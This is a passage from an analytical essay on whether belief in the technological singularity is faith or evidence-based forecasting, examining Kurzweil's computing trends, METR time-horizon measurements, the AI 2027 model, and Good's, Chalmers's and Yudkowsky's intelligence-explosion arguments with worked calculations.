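Vinge then concedes that some of the people involved may be "somewhat fideistic". He says that is fine, because without some faith in entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures but also fewer innovations. He may well be right, but he is defending faith as useful, not as accurate. An investor might do well by backing twenty overconfident founders, even though she would be foolish to forecast that all twenty will succeed.

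### Would the same scheme condemn climate projections?

Suppose a climatologist expects the world to be at least two degrees warmer in 2100 than it was in the late nineteenth century. She isn't an empiricist in the paper's sense, because nobody can perceive the year 2100. She has no proof either, because her premises about the atmosphere and future emissions are not certain. If she needs a proof, as strong rationalists say, she is a fideist too.

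One could reply that a warmer climate involves no unseen beings and so falls outside the class. That exemption would be odd, since mentioning a new kind of being doesn't mean a forecast needs better evidence.

Weak rationalism accommodates climatology better. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, judged that there was at least a two-in-three chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius. Climatologists also make projections conditional on a particular path of emissions, so they don't have to predict what governments will do. The scheme therefore allows probabilistic forecasts, but only at its weakest grade, where the argument about super-Turing minds no longer matters much. The dispute at that grade is about how probable the premises are, and the scheme contains no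 method for measuring that.

The weakest-link rule can also mislead. Suppose each of the three premises has a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. Every premise counts as probable, yet the chance that all three are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

so the argument gives only about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence. The rule is too generous to believers here, but it can also be too harsh. If there were two independent ways to build human-level AI, each with a 45 percent chance of working, an argument based on either one alone would fall below an even bet. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 70 percent. To satisfy the rule, a defender would have to combine both routes in a single premise.

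Belief is also yes or no in this scheme. Someone who gives the singularity a 20 percent chance does not believe it will happen, so the charge of fideism doesn't apply to her, even though 20 percent might be far too high.

### The toddler and the novice programmer

Bringsjord and Bringsjord also appealed to everyday observation. In a 2011 abstract with the same title, they wrote that "a sharp toddler of today makes a mockery" of any machine built to communicate in natural language, and counted this as evidence against the singularity. They added that unless people welcomed belief in the singularity as "a religious view of the lowest order", nobody should take it seriously. The 2012 chapter repeats the toddler comparison and adds the claim that no machine could take the standard mathematical definition of an arbitrary function on the whole numbers and write a program to compute it, even for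 functions as simple as those in an introductory programming class. Vinge was surprised by this claim and thought the task sounded feasible with the computers of 2012.

By 2026 language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, write such classroom programs routinely. For example, a student can type in this definition of the factorial function

f(0) = 1, f(n) = n × f(n − 1)

and get working code within seconds. If "arbitrary" means every function whatever, no machine will ever meet the challenge, because there are more functions than there are possible programs. But no human programmer could meet it either, so the classroom version is the fair one.

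The toddler comparison has held up almost as badly, since language models hold long conversations on subjects no toddler could follow. But toddlers also communicate without words, as when a child points at a dog and checks that her mother is looking. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* mentions limits in chatbots' perceptual and social awareness, but notes that many people are working to overcome them.

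If the machines' failures counted against human-level AI, their later success has to count in its favour. Let H be the claim that human-level AI will come within the century, and E the claim that machines will meet the challenge by 2026. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The probability of H before the result is known is a weighted average of its probability after a success and after a failure. If failure would lower it, success must raise it, though the increase could be small. A critic might say that writing classroom programs turned out to need less intelligence than everyone thought. Vinge had complained that people declare milestones trivial once machines have passed them, and a critic who makes this argument should explain what was wrong with the old marker and name a new one. The success is also mainly evidence about human-level AI, and provides much less evidence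 about whether such an AI would set off an intelligence explosion.

It doesn't vindicate the believers of 2012 either. The authors insist that their conclusion "in no way implies" that the singularity won't happen, because they are judging what people had reason to believe at the time. For the same reason, their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to someone who forms the belief in 2026, when the evidence is different.

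### Is there anything definite to forecast?

Critics who call singularity belief fideism and those who reply to them both assume that "singularity" names something people could have evidence about. In 2023 a philosopher challenged this assumption by arguing that the word has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all, and that each option is bad for believers.

In the literal sense, a singularity is a point where a formula stops working, and such points probably never occur in nature. A rough formula for water circling a drain makes its speed a constant divided by its distance from the centre:

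s = c / r

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a point where a formula gives an infinite value. A formula for the speed of swirling water does this at the centre, where the radius is zero, but real water never reaches infinite speed. In the metaphorical sense, the singularity is a radical change that accelerating technology will cause, but the same data also fit an S-curve that levels off. One philosopher argues that if the word has neither sense, the claim that a singularity is coming soon is meaningless and people should drop the concept. The philosopher grants that machines might still become more intelligent than humans.

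The literal option is more plausible than it sounds. Water speeds up as it nears a drain, and the formula for its speed can be roughly right until just before it fails. Growth could likewise follow a hyperbolic curve far past human abilities, then slow down at some physical limit. The objection to the metaphorical option is about evidence, not meaning. If the data fit two curves equally well, the forecast is poorly supported but still definite enough to be wrong. Metaphors can also have exact definitions. A stock-market crash involves no literal collision, but an economist can define one as a fall of 20 percent within a month.

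The trilemma is a stronger objection to people who never choose a definition. Altman, for example, announced a singularity with no tipping point, and it is hard to think of a measurement that could have contradicted him.

Defenders can answer by dropping the word "singularity" and naming a measurable event. Turing named one in 1950, when he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a human so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello say this prediction fell completely flat. They dismiss Turing's conditions as "niceties", but nobody could have checked the prediction without conditions of this kind.

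A forecaster today might give a 20 percent chance that world economic output, adjusted for inflation, will double within some four-year period before 2040. Doubling takes about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth, while doubling in four years requires about 19 percent. Critics could ask how the forecaster arrived at 20 percent, and by 2040 everyone would know whether the doubling had happened.

The drawback of this precision is that the event could happen without the singularity. Output might double, for example, while people remained in control of their machines. Loss of foresight is harder to measure, but researchers could do it by asking skilled forecasters the same kinds of questions each year about the following year and checking whether their errors grew. They would also have to rule out other causes, since a major war would make the next year hard to predict too.

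## The case that the singularity is an ordinary forecast from trends

Defenders who rely on trends say they predict the singularity much as a chip company plans a factory. The company measures how fast its products have improved, assumes the improvement will continue for a few more years, and builds for the chips it expects to make. Nobody calls that faith, and these defenders say Kurzweil does the same thing over a longer period.

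In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that forecasters usually go wrong by assuming that change will continue at today's pace. For example, when the project to sequence the human genome began, critics pointed out that the work would take thousands of years at the speed then possible. The machines got faster, and the researchers finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule, so a forecast based on the initial speed would have been too long by a factor of hundreds.

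### What Kurzweil plots

Kurzweil's main chart plots how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines belong to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 American census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits (the chips now in every computer).

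Moore's law covers only chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in the 1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Kurzweil expected this doubling to stop by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But he claims that the growth in computing per dollar began long before chips existed and will continue after them.

Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the points on Kurzweil's chart curve upwards. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He therefore calls the growth double exponential. The chart is the strongest part of his case, since few economic forecasters have a century of data.

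### Why he expects the growth to continue

Kurzweil explains the trend as feedback, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he writes this as two equations. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

More knowledge makes better computers, and better computers add knowledge faster. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is exponential growth:

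W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t)

He then adds that people spend exponentially more on computing as it becomes more useful, which makes the growth double exponential.

The result depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Kurzweil considers the model conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But later discoveries could also be harder to make. A more general equation allows for both possibilities:

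dW/dt = cW^b

If b is 1, growth is exponential. If b is ½, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time, and if b is 2, it reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil doubts the last case because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He prefers the double exponential because it matches his data. Therefore, the equations show how feedback could have produced the chart, but they aren't separate evidence that the growth will continue.

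Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that as a technology approaches its limit, researchers come under pressure to find a successor, which then follows its own S-curve to higher performance. He counts at least four such replacements in the history of computing, and he proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, as the next one.

A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new technology arrives on time and brings a large enough gain. Suppose each technology lasts 20 years and raises performance a thousandfold. Performance then doubles about every two years for as long as new technologies keep coming. If the gains shrink from a thousandfold to a hundredfold to tenfold, the chain as a whole levels off too. Four past transitions are some reason to expect a fifth, but they are little evidence of how large the next gain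 will be.

*Singularity review repost* (2012), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, cites Moore's remark that the industry's plans never extended more than two or three generations ahead. At about two years per generation, engineers could see roughly four to six years ahead. Kurzweil could answer that they could see no further ahead in 1975, and the growth continued anyway.

### From the chart to 2029 and 2045

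To get from computing per dollar to human-level AI, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing in about 2023.

The estimate is rough, but when a quantity grows exponentially, even a large error in the target changes the date fairly little. The 2005 appendix uses a basic figure of 10¹⁶, and 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes the finer behaviour of each neuron. In the formula Kurzweil fitted to his chart, the higher figure moves the date only from 2023 to about 2031.

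Errors in the growth rate matter more. In 2022 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 graphics card for about $1,600, or close to $1,000 at 2001 prices. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, or up to 7 × 10¹⁴ at the low precision that is enough for much AI work. Kurzweil's formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ for that year. Computing per dollar kept growing, but more slowly than the formula predicted.

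Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected researchers to get the software mainly by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods. In *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and machines that pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. Becker, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes his repeated claim that AI will match people at every human ability by 2029.

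For 2045 he returns to hardware. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, which he takes to be the capacity of ten billion human brains. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it will buy a billion times as much:

10²⁶ × (10¹² / 10³) = 10³⁵ calculations per second

That is a billion times the capacity of the human race, the level he chose for the singularity. In the appendix to the same book, however, he writes that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second in about 2049. The difference is small for a forecast over forty years, but it suggests that the method isn't precise enough to pick out a single year.

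| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Computing per dollar grew at least exponentially during the twentieth century | Data |
| New technologies will keep it growing until the 2040s | Extrapolation from the data |
| A brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second | A rough estimate |
| Researchers will have human-level software by 2029 | An assumption |
| A billionfold increase in capacity will be a singularity | A choice of threshold |

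The forecast depends most on the assumption about software, because the chart shows only the price of computing, not what machines can do with it. A chess program from 1990 would play better on a faster computer, but it still couldn't summarize a contract.

Kurzweil has answered the objection that software improves more slowly than hardware by citing a benchmark from a 2010 report to the American president. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. The benchmark shows that software can improve as fast as hardware. But the researchers had an exact statement of the problem and could check every answer, whereas nobody has specified exactly what intelligence requires.

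### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain science institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not for a very long time. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long passages from both sides.

Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is an assertion about how past rates of progress predict future ones, not a physical law, and that such assertions "will work until they don't". They also argued that running today's software faster would not be enough. They thought smarter software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that researchers were "just scraping the surface" of it.

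AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides this part of the argument into three possible routes to the software. Researchers could understand the brain, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves considered each unlikely by 2045. For duplication, they gave the example of a bird, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also discusses. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together.

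Allen and Greaves expected slow progress because of what they called the "complexity brake." As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage quoted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves said that the brain was getting harder to understand as researchers learned more, because a closer look revealed more variation among neurons. They also said that major discoveries arrive irregularly, and one of their examples was long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together.

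A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen did not appear to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written to answer such criticisms. To the claim that trends hold only until they stop, he responded that Allen had confused one technology with the longer trajectory. In his example, engineers eventually stopped making vacuum tubes smaller, but as that limit approached, pressure grew to research a replacement.

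His answer about the brain was that its design must repeat the same patterns many times, because the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for it. If every neural circuit had a unique design, he argued, describing the brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. He estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms. He also said that researchers would work out what each region does and borrow its methods, rather than simulate a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it.

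The genome argument is a good reply to the claim that every circuit is unique, but it doesn't remove the complexity brake. A short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people have studied the game for more than two thousand years without fully understanding it.

*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* sides with Allen, objecting that Kurzweil seems to infer that people will solve all the hard problems to come because they solved hard problems in the past. AI Impacts criticizes the other side. Allen and Greaves describe progress as slow and the distance as long, but without measures of either, nobody can tell whether 2045 is too early.

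Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the premise that engineers have to understand intelligence before they can build it. He pointed out that scanners already let people model systems they don't understand. He was right to reject that premise, since engineers built language models without a detailed theory of cognition, but they did it by training the models on text, with little help from brain scans. This counts against both Allen and Greaves's account of what advanced software requires and Kurzweil's preferred route, although Kurzweil's 2001 essay did mention training neural networks and having computers read the world's literature.

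### Is technological progress like a gas?

Kurzweil replied by defending the word "law", arguing that most scientific laws are regularities that emerge from a large number of smaller events. The laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely, even though nobody can predict where a particular molecule will go. In the same way, he argued, computing per dollar follows a predictable path, although each technology project is unpredictable.

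This shows that a law of technology needn't be a law of fundamental physics, and that unpredictable parts can make up a predictable whole. Whether they do in this case depends on how the parts are related.

Molecules in an ordinary gas move almost independently, so their variations cancel out. If n independent contributions each vary by a typical amount σ, their average varies by only σ/√n. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, which makes the variation in the average about one part in a hundred billion. But if every pair of contributions has a correlation ρ above zero, the variance of the average is

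σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

and it never falls below ρσ², however many contributions there are. Chip projects are correlated in this way. The companies buy equipment from the same few suppliers, compete for the same investment, and face the same physical limits. A war that closed the main factories would affect thousands of projects at once, and their number would not average it away.

Physicists can also derive the gas laws statistically, which explains why the laws hold and when to expect exceptions, such as when there are very few molecules. They can repeat an experiment with another box of gas, but the history of computing has happened only once. Kurzweil's 49 machines all come from that one history, and later designers learned from earlier ones, so the machines aren't independent trials.

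Kurzweil could reply that other technologies provide the repetition. His essay also charts computer memory, internet hosts, DNA sequencing and wireless communication. These are useful additions, though several improved because chips did. They are also weaker evidence if he would have left out a technology that failed to improve.

### Did Kurzweil choose favourable series?

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet says people usually defend claims of exponential progress with badly chosen measures. He gives the example of the number of patents filed each year in the United States, which he says measures how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances. He argues that scientific progress is linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially and each generation builds on the last.

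Some series look very different from Kurzweil's. Processor clock speed, for instance, rose quickly until the mid-2000s and has risen little since. A chart of computing per dollar doesn't show this slowdown, because manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead. Kurzweil has a fair reason to use computing per dollar, since a buyer cares about the total amount of computing, not how the manufacturer achieved it.

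Medicine is a harder case for Kurzweil. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, an exponential decline. Kurzweil can say that his law applies to information technologies, and that medicine will become one as biologists learn to treat genes as software. But he needs to define an information technology in advance, because nothing could contradict the law if a field counted as one only after it started to improve exponentially.

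None of this casts doubt on the measurements of computing per dollar. It does weaken the wider claim that progress as a whole is accelerating. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade, and the total comes out right if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

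The arithmetic is simple, but no one can directly measure a year of progress. Chollet and Kurzweil could both be right if exponentially cheaper computing produces discoveries only at a steady rate.

### Measuring what AI can do

Defenders now have better evidence than the price of computing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the models' abilities directly by comparing them with skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. If a model has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours, METR estimates that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may take much less time.

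METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In METR's 2025 paper, the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

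The time horizon has grown faster since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though METR corrected its method two months later and some recent values fell by up to 20 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The rise from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or about one every four and a half months.

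Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out at about 16 points a year, with no sign of levelling off.

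Recent AI progress is close to a straight line on Epoch's scale, while METR's time horizon appears to grow exponentially. Both results can hold, because a fixed gain in points on Epoch's scale could correspond to a fixed multiple of the time horizon, just as decibels rise in equal steps each time the power of a sound is multiplied by the same factor. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" therefore depends partly on the chosen scale.

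These measures are much closer than Kurzweil's chart to what a singularity forecast is about, and they replace his assumption about software with observations of software at work. But they cover only a few years, and METR's tasks come mostly from software work that the researchers can score. A model that fails half the time also cannot yet replace an employee.

### Extending the time horizon

A forecaster might ask when the horizon will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours, the number of doublings needed is

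log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

The date depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date, counted from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
| Four months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | 787 days | April 2028 |

An 89-day doubling time matches METR's January figure for progress since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) reported a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80 percent horizon. A doubling time of 207 days is close to the seven months in METR's original paper. If the starting value were 20 percent too high, the dates would move by only one to two months, but calculating the trend from a different past period can move them by more than a year.

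The fastest rate may not last. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent speed came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small share of the budget, but not once it became a large share. Asking what caused a trend and how long the cause will last is ordinary forecasting.

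For early October 2026, the three doubling times imply horizons of about 80, 48 and 27 hours, from the fastest rate to the slowest. METR can't yet tell which is right. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as having a horizon of at least 16 hours.

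### Forecasts with shrinking doubling times

All these dates assume exponential growth, which stays finite and so never reaches a singularity. For the trend itself to produce one, its doubling time would have to shrink.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, relies partly on this idea. The accompanying timeline model allows for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the one before. If one doubling takes T months, infinitely many take

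T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

Applying this rule to the example, with a first doubling of four months, gives these dates:

| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (about one working month) | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| 12,000 hours (about six working years) | June 2029 | April 2028 |
| 12.6 million hours (about 6,300 working years) | October 2032 | January 2029 |
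| Infinite | Never | June 2029 |

The forecasters had three reasons for including this possibility. Moving from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. A machine that could do any human task, however long, would have no finite time horizon, so the curve would have to steepen at some point. AI systems might also speed up AI research. The faster growth since 2024 fits a steepening curve, but it fits a single change from one constant rate to another equally well.

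In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed criticism of the model. He objected that the superexponential curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of the starting horizon, so AI's present abilities hardly affect the forecast. This follows from the formula above, because the limit of 10T depends on neither the starting horizon nor the target. He also argued that the forecasters had given too little evidence for this curve and that it fitted the earlier measurements poorly. The forecasters accepted some of his points and revised the model, but still allowed for superexponential growth.

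An older argument points in the opposite direction. Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, suggests that designing a mind may become harder as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then make a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a 19 percent improvement, and the gains would keep shrinking:

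2^(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2

All the improvements together would only double the AI's intelligence. The essayist Gwern rejects complexity arguments of this kind because an AI could settle for good approximate solutions, and because even a modest advantage in intelligence might have large effects. Naam's square is an assumption, as is the 10 percent in the timeline model.

Measurements could eventually show whether doubling times are constant or shrinking, but not soon. The two curves in the table reach a horizon of 167 hours only two months apart, well within the uncertainty about the current rate. They separate clearly only when tasks take years, and to measure such horizons directly, METR would need people to spend years on a test.

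## The case that rests on a mechanism instead of a trend

METR may need years to find out whether its doubling times are shrinking. Some defenders think they don't have to wait, because their case never depended on a curve. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky told Horgan that the only threshold he cares about is the point at which AI software can strongly improve itself. He said no graph shows progress towards that point, so nobody can use one to estimate how far off it is. He and others argue from what such software would do once it existed.

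### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

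I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge later quoted. The forecast was wrong, but that doesn't refute the argument, which contains no date.

The third step is sound. If people built the machine, and it can build something better than people can, then it can build something better than itself. The fourth step also assumes that each new machine is a better designer than the one that made it, and that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. In Naam's example, each machine improves on the last, but all the improvements together only double the first one's intelligence.

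### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) reformulated the argument so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. People will build AI before long.
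2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. He doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost empty.

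His timing is much looser than Kurzweil's. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He rejects forecasts based on hardware trends because he thinks the main obstacle is finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

Chalmers calls the first premise the equivalence premise, and he supports it partly with evolution. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. A critic can answer that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. A critic can also object that minds compute more than Turing machines can. Chalmers admits that every route to AI had proved surprisingly hard, and that the failure of earlier optimistic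 predictions should change people's expectations.

The extension premise is that human-level machines will be followed by more intelligent ones. Chalmers bases it on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may not be either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, because companies build today's leading models with machine learning.

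The amplification premise is that machines slightly beyond human level will lead to machines far beyond it, and it contains the assumptions missing from Good's argument. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural objection to it.

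Chalmers's argument doesn't need the disputed idea of general intelligence. It works with any ability that helps a person or machine create systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. An explosion in programming ability would matter outside programming only if other abilities, such as doing science, rose with it. Chalmers thinks many would, but he calls the extent an open question.

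He expects motives to be the most likely defeaters, since people may decide not to build such machines, and the machines may decide not to build successors. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government wouldn't block the research, because a rival country might then get there first. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that Vinge had listed the same competitive pressure among the forces driving towards a singularity. But this argument depends on how governments and companies behave, and people have sometimes agreed to give up dangerous technologies. For example, most countries have signed treaties banning biological and chemical weapons.

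### Causes and curves

In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) blog post, Yudkowsky matched the three usual meanings of "singularity" to three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
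| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until physics sets a limit |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Kurzweil's detailed forecasts conflict with the horizon claim. Anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should speed up once machines are doing the research. Yudkowsky, who belongs to the third school, also complained about a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", held by people who have heard none of these arguments and dismiss the subject as "geek religion".

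Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all along one steady trend. Kurzweil replied that the superhuman machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if such a mind still took eighteen months or two years to double chip speed.

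He illustrates the difference between understanding a cause and extending a curve with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While k was below 1, the neutron count rose whenever Fermi pulled out a control rod, then levelled off. When Fermi pulled the rod out another twelve inches, he predicted that this time the count would not level off. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Someone who knew only the graph would have expected the count to level off again, as it had every time before.

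Economists call the same problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a past relationship between inflation and unemployment would break down once the central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers would change their expectations. The lesson is not to extend a pattern when its causes are about to change. Yudkowsky thinks this applies to a world in which machines do the research.

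Yudkowsky's main opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, who also expects very rapid growth but distrusts this way of predicting it. Hanson argued that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. For instance, nobody can measure the difficulty of chip design directly, as they can the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky concedes that it is hard to fit complicated models to limited data, and claims to predict only the rough direction. Fermi had measured how neutrons behave in uranium before he made his prediction, but researchers have no comparable measurements for a machine that redesigns itself.

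### When improvements fade and when they run away

In an intelligence explosion, k is the size of each improvement divided by the size of the one before. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the next improvement is 5 percent and the one after that is 2.5 percent, so k is ½. If k is 1.1, the improvements are 10 percent, 11 percent, 12.1 percent and so on.

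| Generation | k = ½ (fades) | k = 1 (steady) | k = 1.1 (runs away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 2.59 | 4.36 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 6.73 | 134 |

All three machines improve by the same amount in the first generation, so an observer could not tell them apart at that point. The fading machine never gets more than about 21 percent better than it was at the start. The steady one passes 100 times its original capability in the forty-ninth generation.

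Good's and Chalmers's arguments therefore require improvements to continue for dozens of generations, though not forever. Even a slow decline in the size of the improvements would prevent this. If each improvement were 95 percent as large as the one before, capability would level off at about seven times its starting value.

The time between generations matters as much as the size of the improvements. Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that if computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' own time, and the researchers run on those computers, the doublings will take two years, then one, then six months, and so on. All of them would fit into four years. But suppose that each generation is 10 percent better than the last and also takes 10 percent longer to design, with the first taking one year. After n generations, capability is 1.1ⁿ and the elapsed time t is 10 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) years, so

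capability = 1 + 0.1t

That is linear growth over time, with no explosion, even though the machines keep improving by 10 percent per generation. The dispute is therefore about whether each gain in capability brings a proportionate or larger gain in the rate of improvement per year. If the gain is proportionate, growth is exponential, and if it is larger, growth is hyperbolic.

### Thorstad's objections

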